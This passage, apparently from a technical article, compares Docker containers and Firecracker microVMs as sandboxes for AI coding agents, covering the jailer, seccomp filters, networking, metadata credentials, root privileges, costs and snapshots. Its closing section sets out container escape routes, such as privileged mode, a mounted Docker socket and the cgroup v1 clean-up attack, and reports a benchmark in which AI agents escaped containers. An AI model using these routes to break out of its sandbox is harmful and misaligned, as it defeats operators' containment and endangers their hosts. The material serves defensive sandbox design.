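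PCI has since made other features possible. Firecracker's *Device Hotplugging* describes how an operator can add a disk or network interface to a running microVM. This feature requires PCI and is still a preview. Firecracker doesn't notify the guest of the new device, so someone in the guest has to start a scan to find it. In June 2026, a developer proposed letting guests use physical PCI devices in a pull request to Firecracker. This would change the boundary more, because a hostile guest would control real hardware instead of a device emulated by a few hundred lines of code.

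### The jailer and the filters

Agache and colleagues built the jailer in case a bug lets a guest inject code into the VMM. An attacker who did this would be outside the virtual machine and could make system calls to the host kernel, as a program in a Docker container can. The jailer therefore adds a second line of defence, using the same mechanisms that Docker relies on as its first line of defence.

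The jailer does much of what runc does. According to an older copy of Firecracker's jailer documentation, the jailer starts as root, creates a directory for the microVM and copies the Firecracker program into it. It applies any cgroup limits the operator has set. It then moves into a new mount namespace, makes the directory its root and detaches the host's old root. Inside the new root, it creates the device files for KVM and network interfaces. Finally, it switches to an unprivileged user and replaces itself with Firecracker.

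An attacker who takes over the VMM would find little in this directory besides the Firecracker program, a few device files and the microVM's own kernel and disk images. The operator has to put the images there beforehand because Firecracker can't open files outside the directory.

Some of the isolation depends on the operator. The 2020 paper describes the jailer as giving Firecracker its own PID and network namespaces, but the documentation lists both as options. Without them, the process shares the host's process numbers and network interfaces, although it still runs as an unprivileged user in a nearly empty directory.

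Firecracker itself installs the seccomp filters, one for each kind of thread. According to Firecracker's seccomp documentation, the API thread gets its filter just before it starts accepting requests, and the other threads get theirs just before the guest runs its first instruction. Because the filters are installed after setup, they don't have to allow system calls that only setup needs.

Firecracker's system call filters can be much stricter than Docker's because Firecracker is one known program. In 2020 its filter needed to allow only 24 system calls, compared with about 350 names in Docker's default profile, and it also checked the calls' arguments. In a container, a blocked call usually returns an error to one program, but in Firecracker it can end the process and the whole virtual machine with it.

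A separate filter for each thread helps less than it may seem to, because the threads share one address space. An attacker who can run code in one thread may be able to alter another's memory and make it issue calls that the first can't. Weissman and colleagues also point out that Firecracker's device services share a process with the virtual machine. It is safer to assume that an attacker who has fully taken over the process can make every call allowed to any of its threads, not only those on the shortest list.

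Firecracker is easy to run without these protections. The getting-started guide omits the jailer for simplicity and starts Firecracker with `sudo`, so the VMM runs as root and can see the host's files. The guide's command for building Firecracker from source produces a debug version, which has no default seccomp filters. The guide says its setup is for demonstration only. If a developer keeps that setup for an agent anyway, the KVM boundary remains, but a single exploitable bug in the VMM could give the agent root on the host.

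Neither the jailer nor the filters would help much against a flaw in KVM. They confine the Firecracker process, but KVM is part of the host kernel, and an attacker who gains control there can bypass both.

### How much code is left

Agache and colleagues counted 28 times as many lines of code in QEMU as in Firecracker, whose total included tests and automatically generated code. But both also need KVM. With KVM included, Firecracker has about 170,000 lines and QEMU has about 1.52 million, about nine times as many.

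These totals come from 2020, and Firecracker has since gained PCI support, several devices and the ability to attach devices to a running virtual machine. Its code is probably larger now, though much of the new code is optional and a guest can't reach a device that the operator hasn't configured.

Firecracker is written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that are common in C, the language of both QEMU and KVM. But this protection covers only Firecracker's own code. In 2020, more than two thirds of the combined Firecracker and KVM code was in KVM, which runs with the host kernel's full privileges.

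Counting lines of code is a harder way to compare Firecracker with Docker, because a container can reach only some parts of the host kernel. Agache and colleagues cite a study by Williams and colleagues, which found that the host kernel ran fewer distinct functions for programs in virtual machines than for programs that ran on it directly. This is better evidence for a second kernel than the comparison with QEMU, because a Docker user who moved to Firecracker would not be giving up QEMU.

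### What root in the guest can do

Suppose an agent with root in a microVM receives an injected instruction to take over the host, as in the Docker example. Docker's layers would block most of what the agent tries. The guest kernel allows nearly all of it, but the effects stay in the guest. The agent can set the guest's clock and mount every disk it finds, all of which are virtual. If the guest kernel supports modules, the agent can load one, which runs in the guest's kernel mode. If it restarts the microVM, the Firecracker process exits and the host keeps running.

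An agent that compromises its guest kernel still doesn't gain direct control over the host. Copy Fail, a 2026 flaw, let programs alter the kernel's cached copies of files. Those copies belong to the host kernel in a container but to the guest kernel in a microVM, so a program that exploits the flaw inside a microVM corrupts only the guest's view of its own disk. Operators still have to update guest kernels if different users or agents share a microVM, because only the guest kernel separates them from each other.

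An attacker with root in the guest has more ways to attack the boundary. An ordinary program in the guest can't normally write to the virtio queues or the device addresses, but root can often gain control of the guest kernel and so of both. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a security bulletin about a flaw in Firecracker's PCI code, describes an attacker who already has root in the guest. Running the agent as an ordinary user inside its microVM would put some flaws out of its reach, unless it can exploit the guest kernel to become root. A coding agent would then lose some of the freedom to install and configure software that makes a microVM attractive.

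## How network traffic leaves each sandbox

The sandbox's network determines whether hostile code can send a stolen access token to an attacker's server. Docker and Firecracker build that network largely from the same parts of the host kernel, although the agent's packets start in different places.

### Several networks on one kernel

A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, among other things, according to Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*. Two containers can therefore both run a web server on port 80. An agent that connects to 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself, reaches only programs in its own namespace, so it can't reach a database listening on the host's 127.0.0.1.

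The host kernel keeps all of these tables and rules, and it uses the same code for every namespace. A new network namespace isn't connected to anything, so Docker connects it with a veth pair, two virtual interfaces that work like the ends of a cable. Docker puts one end in the container, usually named `eth0`, and attaches the other to a bridge on the host. The bridge is a software network switch that passes data between the interfaces attached to it.

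### A download from a Docker container

Suppose the agent runs a package manager to download a package over HTTPS from a registry at 198.51.100.7, port 443. The container's address is 172.17.0.2 and the host's is 192.168.1.20. The package manager has already looked up the registry's address.

1. The package manager makes system calls to create a socket and connect it. The host kernel creates the socket in the container's namespace, picks a free port, say 40000, and starts keeping the state of the TCP connection, such as which data the registry has acknowledged. It then builds the first packet.
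2. The host kernel consults the container's routing table, which gives 172.17.0.1 as the way out, and sends the packet through the virtual cable.
3. The host kernel's bridge code reads the packet's Ethernet header. Since 172.17.0.1 is the bridge's own address, the packet goes to the host's routing code and not to another container.
4. The host kernel reads the IP and TCP headers, applies the host's firewall rules and works out that the packet has to leave through the network card.
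5. The host kernel replaces the source address 172.17.0.2 with 192.168.1.20 and records the change in a table. This form of address translation is called masquerading.
6. The host kernel's driver passes the packet to the network card.

The request appears to come from the host, so the registry replies to 192.168.1.20, port 40000. The host kernel finds the connection in its table, restores the container's address and delivers the packet over the bridge and the cable to the socket.

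The package manager encrypts the request before handing it to the kernel, so the host kernel can read the addresses and ports but not which package the agent requested.

### The same download from a microVM

Firecracker connects a guest to the host through a TAP device. In *Virtual networking 101*, Majkowski describes this as a virtual network card connected to a program instead of a wire. He adds that the host then typically acts as the guest's router and firewall.

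In Firecracker's network guide, the TAP device has the address 172.16.0.1 and the guest has 172.16.0.2. The download now goes as follows:

1. The package manager makes the same system calls, but to the guest kernel. The guest kernel creates the socket, keeps the TCP state and builds the packet.
2. The guest kernel consults its own routing table. Its network driver puts the packet into a virtio queue with a short header in front and notifies Firecracker, as the disk driver does for a write.
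3. Firecracker finds the packet in guest memory and writes it to the TAP device with a system call. It doesn't have to follow the TCP connection to do this.
4. The packet enters the host kernel as if it had come from another machine. The host kernel reads its Ethernet, IP and TCP headers, applies the firewall rules and chooses the network card.
5. The host kernel replaces 172.16.0.2 with the host's address and records the change.
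6. The host kernel's driver passes the packet to the network card.

The reply takes the same path back. Firecracker reads it from the TAP device and copies it into a receive queue, and the guest kernel matches it to the socket.

### What the guest kernel takes over

From the fourth step on, the two downloads are almost identical. The guest kernel separates the agent from the host much less for network traffic than for files, which reach the host only as numbered disk blocks.

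Programs in a container could exploit Copy Fail through the host kernel's socket code. In Firecracker, the guest kernel handles programs' socket calls instead. When the host kernel only forwards the guest's packets, it doesn't keep the guest's TCP state, but it tracks each connection for address translation.

The host code that reads packets remains exposed, and root in the guest can fill a packet with any bytes. Root in a default Docker container can also send hand-crafted packets, so Firecracker differs less from Docker here than it seems to.

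A microVM also adds Firecracker's network device and the host kernel's TAP driver to this path. The sender can use the short header in front of each packet to have the receiver calculate a checksum or split a large packet into smaller ones. According to Majkowski, the header contains the position of the checksum and the size of the smaller packets, and checksum and splitting features like these are essential for good performance. But the host kernel then has to process numbers that may come from a hostile guest, and a flaw in the TAP path became public in 2026.

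### Defaults and alternatives

Docker gives a container network access by default, whereas a Firecracker microVM has none until the operator adds a network device. An operator who follows the usual guides for either one ends up with a sandbox that has open access to the internet.

| Set-up | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Docker, default bridge | The internet, the local network, the host and every other container on the bridge |
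| Docker, a separate bridge network | The same, but only the containers on that network |
| Docker, host networking | Everything the host can reach, including services on the host's 127.0.0.1 |
| Docker, no networking | Only programs in its own container |
| Firecracker, no network interface | Only programs in its own guest |
| Firecracker, TAP device set up as in the guide | The internet, the local network, the host and possibly other microVMs |
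| Firecracker, vsock only | Host programs that the operator has connected to it |

Docker's *Bridge network driver* warns that unrelated containers can communicate on the default bridge, because every container without a named network joins it. Agents that work for different people therefore need separate networks. An operator can also use the `enable_icc` option to turn off traffic between containers on a bridge.

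Machines outside the host can't normally open connections to a container unless a developer publishes a port, for example to view the agent's test server in a browser. Unless the developer specifies an address, Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses, so colleagues on the same office network can open the page too. A firewall managed with `ufw`, the usual tool on Ubuntu, doesn't prevent this. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that Docker diverts the traffic before it reaches `ufw`'s rules.

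With host networking, the container shares the host's network namespace, and Docker creates no firewall rules for it. The agent can also reach the host's abstract Unix sockets, which are local connection points that have no file and that network namespaces normally separate. A container with no networking suits a test run whose packages are already installed, but an agent inside it can't download anything or call a language model over the internet.

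In Firecracker's guide, each microVM gets its own TAP device and a subnet of four addresses, two of which are usable. A second microVM would have 172.16.0.5 for its TAP device and 172.16.0.6 for its guest. On a host with no other firewall rules, the two guests can still reach each other, because the host forwards packets between its interfaces and the guide's sample filter accepts everything by default. That default also makes the guide's rule for letting the guest out to the internet redundant.

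Running Docker on the same host can change whether two microVMs can reach each other. Docker needs the host to forward packets, and if it has to turn forwarding on itself, it also sets the kernel's default policy to drop forwarded packets that no rule accepts. If someone has already turned forwarding on for Firecracker, Docker leaves that policy alone. The outcome may therefore depend on which software the operator set up first.

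Firecracker's guide describes two other arrangements. Attaching the TAP device to a bridge makes the microVM visible on the local network, like another physical machine. Putting each microVM behind address translation in its own network namespace is slower, but lets two clones of one microVM run at once with identical addresses.

A separate network namespace also helps if an attacker takes over the Firecracker process. The attacker can then use only the interfaces that the operator put in that namespace and can't connect to services on the host's 127.0.0.1, as they could from the host's namespace. The jailer can start Firecracker in a separate namespace, but according to Firecracker's jailer documentation it joins an existing one, so the operator has to create the namespace and its connections beforehand, which requires privileges on the host.

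### A channel without a network

The virtio device vsock connects programs in the guest to programs on the host without IP addresses or routes. A vsock address consists of a number for the virtual machine or host and a port number, according to the Linux man page *vsock(7)*.

QEMU normally leaves vsock to the host kernel. QEMU's *RFE*, a request to copy Firecracker's design, notes that all guests then share one set of machine numbers, which the operator has to keep unique. Firecracker avoids the host kernel's vsock code and translates between the guest's vsock connections and Unix sockets on the host, which are local connection points with a file path. *Using the Firecracker Virtio-vsock Device* describes a separate Unix socket for each guest port.

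An agent can use a microVM that has vsock but no network interface. A program on the host sends commands to the guest and receives the output. *Module vsock* documents a Rust library that works this way, exchanging short structured messages with a helper in the guest. The host kernel then doesn't have to parse packets built by the guest, but the host program has to parse the guest's messages. A carelessly written host program could use a reply as a file path or a command.

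In the 2020 design of Lambda, AWS's service for running customers' functions, a process on the host communicated with each microVM over TCP/IP instead of vsock. Agache and colleagues accepted some loss of efficiency to reuse the network device that the microVM already had. They call the protocol between the host process and the microVM important for security because it separates one customer's code from a control system that serves many customers.

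### Services on the host and the metadata address

Both 172.17.0.1 and 172.16.0.1 belong to the host. If a program on the host accepts connections on all addresses, an agent in either sandbox can connect to it unless a firewall rule blocks the connection. Developers often run databases without a password on their own machines because they assume nobody else can reach them. The agent can also reach other machines on the local network, where its requests appear to come from the host.

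On a server rented from a cloud provider, programs can query the provider's metadata service at 169.254.169.254 for information about the server, which may include temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. A hostile package in the sandbox could request these credentials and use them from anywhere.

AWS partly protects its metadata service from containers with a "hop limit", which sets how many network hops the service's response can make when it returns a token. All further requests need this token. With a limit of 1, the response reaches the host, but the host kernel discards it instead of forwarding it to the container. Firecracker's getting-started guide treats this as a problem to solve, because Firecracker's tests ask the metadata service what type of server they are running on, and the request may time out because it passes through Docker. The guide suggests raising the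 limit to 2.

A microVM behind a routed TAP device is also one hop further away, so a limit of 1 keeps it from getting a token too. Raising the limit for one container opens the service to every sandbox on the server. The limit doesn't help with host networking, which adds no hop, or with the older version of the service, which requires no token. Blocking the address outright is safer.

### Where to put the packet filter

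A firewall inside the microVM doesn't protect against an agent with root, because root can delete the rules. In a default Docker container, root lacks CAP_NET_ADMIN, so it can't change the container's firewall rules unless the operator grants that capability. Proxy settings are weaker still, since any program can ignore them and connect directly.

The filter therefore belongs in the host's network namespace, on the host side of the virtual cable or TAP device. The agent's packets must pass through it, but the agent can't access its rules. *ADR-0009*, the design record of a small Firecracker sandbox, adopts this arrangement and estimates that setting up and removing the network takes 50–100 milliseconds per run. The guest image doesn't need any firewall tools. A test checks that the guest can reach the npm package registry but not GitHub.

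In Docker, an operator's own firewall rules belong in a list called `DOCKER-USER`, which the kernel checks before Docker's rules. If the operator's rules are added at the end of the general forwarding list instead, Docker's rules may accept a packet before the kernel reaches them. `DOCKER-USER` covers only forwarded packets, which excludes packets sent to a service on the host. Blocking these requires a rule in the host's list for incoming traffic. With host networking, the agent's packets bypass `DOCKER-USER`.

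Docker 29.0.0 introduced experimental support for nftables, the newer Linux firewall system, and Docker warns that operators who switch may have to move their `DOCKER-USER` rules over. A test like the one in *ADR-0009* is worth repeating after the switch, because operators can't tell from an agent's ordinary work that a filter has stopped working.

A filter should identify a sandbox by its host interface, not its source address. Root in a guest can change the guest's address, and root in a default container can send packets with a forged source address, but neither can change which host interface the packets arrive on. If each microVM has its own TAP device, the host can tell the sandboxes apart. Containers on a shared bridge reach the host's routing code through the same bridge interface, which is another reason to give each agent its own Docker network.

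Even a well-placed filter can't read encrypted requests, so if it allows an address, the agent can send anything there. The operator still has to decide which destinations to allow and how to keep credentials out of the sandbox. The host kernel applies the filter, so an attacker who takes over that kernel from a container can delete the rules, while one who takes over only a guest kernel can't. A filter on a separate machine, such as the cloud provider's firewall, would still be in place in both cases.

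## Root, /dev/kvm and running costs

Setting up a network for either sandbox takes administrator rights on the host. People who ask whether Docker or Firecracker "needs root" may also be asking whether someone must be root to install or start the sandbox, whether the program that keeps it running runs as root, or whether the agent is root inside it. These can vary independently, so an agent can be root in a microVM while the Firecracker process around it runs as an ordinary user.

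| Set-up | What needs root beforehand | Supporting process runs as | On the host, root inside the sandbox is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker, default | Installing and starting the daemon | Root | Root, with most capabilities missing |
| Docker, user IDs remapped | The same | Root | A user ID that owns nothing else |
| Docker, rootless | Installing a few prerequisites, if they are missing | The developer | The developer |
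| Firecracker, started directly | Granting access to `/dev/kvm`; creating any TAP device | The user who started it | Nobody, since only the guest kernel knows its users |
| Firecracker with the jailer | Every start | A dedicated unprivileged user | Nobody |

### The Docker daemon and its socket

A developer can often use `docker run` without being root because the command only sends a request to the Docker daemon, which runs as root. The request goes through a local socket, normally owned by root and the `docker` group. The daemon doesn't check whether the developer could do the same thing without it. It will share any host folder with a container, including the host's root directory, and a process running as root in that container can then change the host's system files.

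Access to the socket therefore amounts to root on the host. Many developers add their account to the `docker` group to avoid typing `sudo`, which gives the same access to any agent they run outside a sandbox. An agent in a container also has this access if someone has mounted the socket there, which Docker doesn't do by default.

### Remapping and rootless mode

An administrator remaps user IDs by setting a daemon option and reserving a range of host user IDs for containers. The daemon still runs as root, and access to its socket gives as much power as before, because anyone who has it can request a container without remapping. A container can use host networking only if the operator turns remapping off for it.

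Docker's *Rootless mode* runs the daemon itself as an ordinary user, inside a user namespace. Installation doesn't need root either if the prerequisites are in place. These include a reserved range of user IDs and two small helper programs that start with root privileges and set up the ID mapping. A program with access to a rootless daemon's socket gets only the privileges of the user who runs the daemon.

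Remapping and rootless mode limit different failures. A flaw in the daemon or runc could give an attacker root on a host with remapping, but only the developer's account on a host with rootless mode. But root in a rootless container normally has the developer's user ID on the host, so if a mistake exposes the developer's home directory to the container, the agent can read the SSH keys there, which a remapped agent generally can't. On a personal laptop, those keys may be worth more than the system files. Running the rootless daemon under a separate account solves this, but brings back file ownership problems in shared project folders, where files would otherwise belong to the developer.

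Docker lists AppArmor, checkpoints and networks that span several hosts as unsupported in rootless mode. Docker's engineers put part of their defence against Copy Fail into AppArmor, so a rootless container on Ubuntu lacks that part.

In rootless mode, Docker needs cgroup version 2 and the service manager systemd to enforce resource limits. Without them, according to Docker, it ignores options such as `--memory` and `--cpus`. Even with them, an ordinary user can typically limit only memory and the number of processes unless an administrator also delegates control of the processor. Docker's usual storage driver, `overlay2`, needs kernel 5.11 or later in rootless mode, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*.

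Before Docker Engine 29.5, host networking in rootless mode put a container in Docker's own network namespace instead of the host's. Docker now calls this a historical limitation, so anyone who relied on the extra separation should check whether it remains after an upgrade.

In both modes, the agent still uses the host kernel. Both can make some flaws harder to exploit, but an attacker who takes control of the host kernel is no longer bound by user IDs.

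### Whether Firecracker needs root

Firecracker doesn't need root, although a production installation does. The Firecracker process needs read and write access to `/dev/kvm`. An administrator can give an ordinary user this access with an access list on the device file or, on some distributions, by adding the user to the `kvm` group. In AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, the user is added to the access list and then starts Firecracker without `sudo`.

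Membership in the `kvm` group grants much less privilege than the `docker` group does. KVM lets users build virtual machines from their own processes' memory but doesn't give them access to anyone else's files. However, it lets them call a complicated part of the host kernel directly, so an operator has good reason not to give the agent access to `/dev/kvm`.

Setting up networking also requires privileges. Firecracker's getting-started guide uses `sudo` to create the TAP device, give it an address, turn on forwarding and add firewall rules. Root can do this once and assign the TAP device to a user, who can then start Firecracker with it. A microVM that has only vsock needs no TAP device, so an ordinary user with access to KVM can start it without root's help.

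The jailer needs privilege every time it runs, for steps such as creating device files and switching to another user. The developers run it as root, although an older copy of Firecracker's jailer documentation says a smaller set of capabilities would be enough. Firecracker's *Investigate running the jailer with reduced set of capabilities* (2019) proposed finding out which ones, but the developers gave the work low priority and set it aside.

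The jailer has root only until it replaces itself with Firecracker. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* advise creating an unprivileged user and group for that process. Giving each microVM its own user is safer still, because an attacker who takes over one Firecracker process then can't open another's disk image. Starting Firecracker through the jailer can therefore leave it with fewer permissions than starting it directly, which gives it the developer's own permissions.

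Anyone building a platform that constantly starts microVMs must also decide which of its programs may call the jailer. Hyper, a tool for managing Firecracker microVMs, keeps its main program unprivileged and gives root only to a small helper. The main program passes the helper only a few values for each microVM, such as its name, user ID and resource limits. The helper reads the path of the Firecracker program and the location of the jail from a trusted configuration file. It therefore accepts a narrower range of requests than the Docker daemon's socket, which accepts nearly any container a client describes.

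### Where KVM is missing

On a physical Linux machine, KVM usually works once the owner turns on virtualization in the firmware settings. A rented virtual server runs under the provider's hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines. `/dev/kvm` works there only if the provider gives the server access to the processor's virtualization features, which is called nested virtualization. The same condition applies to continuous-integration (CI) runners, the machines that build and test code after each change, since they are often virtual machines or containers too.

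AWS, which created Firecracker, was late to offer nested virtualization. Until 2026, its customers had to rent a whole physical machine, called a bare-metal instance. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) mentions that many developers resorted to renting Macs, the smallest and cheapest bare-metal option. Akaike (2026), in *[Update] I tried nested virtualization which is now available on instances*, dates the change to 12 February 2026.

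AWS first offered nested virtualization on three families of Intel instances, C8i, M8i and R8i. *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now also lists several previous-generation and storage-optimized Intel families. AWS doesn't charge extra for nested virtualization, but the customer has to turn it on, either at launch or while the instance is stopped. Firecracker's getting-started guide is out of date on this point, as it still limits KVM on AWS to bare-metal instances.

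Other providers had nested virtualization earlier. InfoQ quotes a developer who was already using KVM inside an Azure virtual machine in 2018, and a Google engineer who recalls getting it to run well on Google's cloud "years ago". Oracle's cloud offers Firecracker users bare metal and, on some types of virtual server, nested virtualization.

With nested virtualization, an agent that escapes from Firecracker reaches the rented server's kernel, but the provider's hypervisor still separates it from other customers. AWS takes responsibility only for that outer boundary. The customer has to secure KVM on the server and everything that runs under it.

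A provider can also withdraw access to /dev/kvm. The training site iximiuz Labs has switched off nested virtualization after a series of serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel. Its lesson *Run Your Second Firecracker microVM* can't run until nested virtualization is back on.

macOS and Windows don't have KVM. A developer can run Firecracker in a Linux virtual machine on either, if the computer supports nesting. ignition, a microVM program for Macs, takes another route and calls Apple's own hypervisor interface. Docker Desktop, the usual way to run Docker on these systems, needs virtualization as well, because it runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine. An agent that breaks out of such a container through a kernel flaw reaches the virtual machine's kernel, and not macOS or Windows directly.

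### What nesting costs

A VM exit from a nested guest goes to the provider's hypervisor before KVM on the rented server can deal with it. Oracle compared a microVM with one virtual processor and 5 GB of memory on a virtual server and on bare metal, with the same type of processor and five trials on each:

| Test in the microVM | Virtual server | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, events per second | 1,607 | 1,663 |
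| Reading memory, MiB per second | 50,261 | 55,765 |
| Random disk reads, MiB per second | 144 | 257 |
| Disk latency, 95th percentile | 0.14 ms | 0.075 ms |

Computation slows only slightly because it causes few exits. Disk access slows much more, which Oracle attributes to the additional hypervisor on the path. However, Oracle doesn't specify the disks behind the two servers, so some of the difference may come from them. It also calls the results illustrative. For a coding agent that unpacks thousands of small files, the slower disk access would matter more than the 3% difference in processor speed.

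### Starting a microVM

According to Agache and colleagues, Firecracker is designed to start running application code in under 125 milliseconds, add less than 5 MB of memory overhead per microVM, and create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. At that rate, a thousand agents would take about seven seconds to start.

An older copy of Firecracker's *Specification* defines the first figure more narrowly, as the time from when Firecracker receives the start request until the guest kernel launches its first program. The test machine is bare metal, and the guest has two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker. Starting the Firecracker process beforehand typically takes another 12 milliseconds and sometimes as much as 60. According to Firecracker's README, automated tests enforce the specification, but the getting-started guide warns that the performance tests may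 fail on anything except bare-metal AWS servers.

A coding agent's microVM is likely to take longer to boot. Agache and colleagues report 150 milliseconds at best with a production kernel and a full set of system programs. In their tests, a network interface added about 20 milliseconds, and logging to the serial console added up to 70. The standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900 milliseconds, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't emulate.

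Evans (2021), an outside user, reports in *Firecracker: start a VM in less than a second* that fairly large Ubuntu guests started in under a second, compared with about a minute for a rented DigitalOcean server and at least 20 seconds for QEMU. Agache and colleagues found that QEMU took only about twice as long as Firecracker to boot the same minimal system, so much of the delay Evans saw with QEMU probably came from QEMU's configuration or the guest's software.

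A Docker container has no kernel to boot, so it usually starts in a fraction of a second if its image is already on the machine. The time saved matters for a platform that creates a new sandbox for every command, but hardly matters for an agent that works for an hour and first has to fetch a project and install its packages.

AWS found even a 125-millisecond start too slow for Lambda when a user was waiting, so it kept a small pool of microVMs already booted. The pool's average size has to equal the rate of new requests multiplied by the time each start takes. At 150 requests per second and 0.125 seconds per start, that is about 19 microVMs.

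### Memory for a thousand idle agents

The 5 MB overhead is the memory the Firecracker process uses for itself. Agache and colleagues measured about 3 MB by subtracting the guest's configured memory from the process's total private memory. The overhead stayed the same regardless of the guest's size. QEMU needed about 131 MB.

The guest's own memory is additional, and for a coding agent it is far larger. The table shows the totals for a thousand microVMs, assuming that each guest has 2 GiB of memory and has used 300 MiB of it, which seems plausible for an idle coding agent.

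| Memory | Per microVM | For 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's overhead, upper limit | 5 MiB | 4.9 GiB |
| Guest at the 128 MiB default of the first release, all in use | 128 MiB | 125 GiB |
| Guest with 2 GiB, all in use | 2 GiB | 2,000 GiB |
| Guest with 2 GiB that has used only 300 MiB | 300 MiB | 293 GiB |

The last row is possible because the host allocates a page only when the guest first uses it. But an idle guest can still hold a lot of memory. If the agent has compiled a large project, the guest kernel may keep the files read during the build in its page cache for hours, and the host can't detect that they are no longer needed. The operator can reclaim some of this memory with the balloon device.

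A thousand Docker containers also need memory for the agents' programs, and each has a shim process that takes a few megabytes, much like Firecracker's overhead. But they don't need a thousand guest kernels with separate page caches. If all the containers use the same image, the host can cache one copy of a library for all of them, while each Firecracker guest normally caches its own.

An operator can promise guests more memory and processor time than the host has. AWS ran Lambda with promises of up to ten times what its hosts had, and tested ratios above twenty. Agache and colleagues call this a statistical bet, which works only if the workloads are unrelated and don't all become busy together. A thousand agents that one company starts for the same job are a poor fit, because they may all begin compiling in the same minute.

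An idle agent costs money even when it uses no processor time, because it still holds memory. Agache and colleagues estimate that memory makes up roughly 40% of the cost of a typical server, so an agent that only holds memory costs about 40% as much as a busy one.

### The guest kernel and disk image

With Docker, the operator has to update images and the host kernel. Firecracker adds a guest kernel to supply and update, and the host kernel, which contains KVM, still needs updates. Under its kernel support policy, Firecracker supports each kernel version it adds for at least two years.

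Some combinations of guest kernel, host kernel and processor need special treatment. According to a 2024 copy of Firecracker's policy, a guest with kernel 5.10 would crash on a host with kernel 4.14 and an AWS Graviton3 processor, because the guest tried to use a processor feature that the host kernel didn't support. Firecracker now hides the feature from the guest in that case.

The sample disk image in Firecracker's getting-started guide uses `root` as both the user name and the password, and its private login key is publicly available. Anyone who can reach a guest running this image over the network can log in, so an operator has to build another image for real work.

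AWS's launch post describes microVMs that share one root file system and each write their changes to a separate disk, so a thousand agents don't need a thousand full copies of the image. Docker's image layers save much the same space without any work by the operator.

### Snapshots

Firecracker can pause a microVM and save its memory and device state to files, which a new Firecracker process can later use to resume the microVM. An older copy of Firecracker's release notes also describes incremental snapshots, which contain only the memory pages that have changed. The operator has to keep a matching copy of the disk.

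An operator can use snapshots to free the memory that idle agents hold. A thousand saved guests with 2 GiB of memory each take up to 2,000 GiB of disk space but no memory until the operator resumes them, and their programs then continue where they stopped. Docker's counterpart, the checkpoint, is experimental.

Many microVMs can also start from one snapshot of a guest that has already booted and installed its tools, and share the memory pages they don't change. If a thousand clones of a 2 GiB guest each change 50 MiB, they need about 51 GiB of memory in total, while separately booted guests could need hundreds. On Macs, ignition uses the same method, and its developer says an idle clone takes almost no processor time.

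Clones begin with identical memory, including the state of their random number generators, so two of them could produce the same encryption key. Firecracker 1.8.0 added a virtual device that notifies the guest when it resumes from a snapshot, and Linux can then reseed its generator. A program that keeps its own random state may continue from the duplicated state. Any access token in the guest's memory is also copied into every clone and stored unencrypted in the snapshot file, so it is safer to take the snapshot before giving the agent any credentials.

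A snapshot also preserves the guest kernel that was running when the operator took it. Replacing the kernel file on the host doesn't update saved guests, so they resume with the old kernel and its flaws. To fix a flaw like Copy Fail, the operator has to boot a fresh guest with the new kernel and retake the shared snapshot. Saved agents also have to restart, and they lose their running programs.

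## Ways out of a Docker container: configuration, runtime and kernel flaws

A Docker operator has no guest kernels or snapshots to keep up to date, but every container on the machine depends on one host kernel and on the programs that set the containers up. An attacker can try to escape a container by exploiting a flaw in either. Often the operator has already given the container so much access that the attacker doesn't need a flaw.

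### Options that switch the protection off

The best-known dangerous option is `--privileged`. According to Trail of Bits' *Understanding Docker container escapes*, it gives the container full access to all devices and lifts the restrictions of seccomp, AppArmor and capabilities. The container keeps its own namespaces, but they do little to restrict root. The host's disk is one of these devices, and a program that can open it can change any file on it, even one with no path in the container.

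Trail of Bits, a security firm, examined an escape from a privileged container in 2019 and found that the attack needed far fewer privileges than `--privileged` grants. It worked for root in a container that had CAP_SYS_ADMIN and no AppArmor profile, on a host with cgroup version 1. The attack used a clean-up feature of that version to make the host kernel start a program outside the container with full privileges. Version 2 doesn't have this feature. Docker's default AppArmor profile stopped the attack even if the container had CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because the profile forbids mounting, but on a version 1 host without AppArmor, adding that capability could be enough.

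| Option | A common reason for using it | Protection it removes |
|---|---|---|
| `--privileged` | Running Docker inside the container; access to hardware | Capability limits, seccomp filter, AppArmor profile and device rules |
| Docker socket mounted in the container | Letting the agent build images or start test containers | All of it, since the agent can request another container with any settings |
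| A writable host directory | Access to a project, or to several at once | The mount namespace, for everything in that directory |
| Added CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Mounting file systems | The capability check on mounting and much else, and the filter on 23 system calls |
| Added CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading a driver | The whole boundary, since the agent can load code into the host kernel |
| seccomp filter turned off | Getting a debugger or browser to work | The check at the start of every system call |
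| Host's PID namespace | Monitoring tools | The separation of process numbers; root can then see host processes and, unless AppArmor prevents it, kill them |

Mounting the Docker socket in an agent's container undoes all the other restrictions, because access to the daemon amounts to root on the host. Mounting it read-only doesn't help, since the agent can still send requests through it. If a coding agent needs Docker to build an image or start a database for its tests, the operator can instead run a second Docker daemon inside the container, but this usually requires `--privileged`.

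A writable host directory is harder to avoid, since a coding agent needs somewhere to save its work. The danger depends on what else is in the directory. If a developer shares a whole home directory, the agent can change the developer's shell start-up file, and the host will run the agent's commands the next time the developer opens a terminal. A project folder can contain similar files, such as Git hooks, which are scripts Git runs at certain points. File permissions offer little protection, because root in a default container is also root on the host.

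Sharing a directory read-only prevents these changes, though an agent can still read any secrets in it. Docker also had a flaw (CVE-2026-135124) that let a process in a container make a read-only shared directory writable while someone was copying files into the container with `docker cp`. Copying the files could then modify the host's directory. Docker fixed the flaw in version 29.10.1, on 24 November 2026.

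In a March 2026 benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents could escape through well-known configuration mistakes but not through kernel flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. OpenAI agents later reached Hugging Face through a chain of vulnerabilities, so the finding about kernel flaws may already be out of date.

### Building what the agent has written

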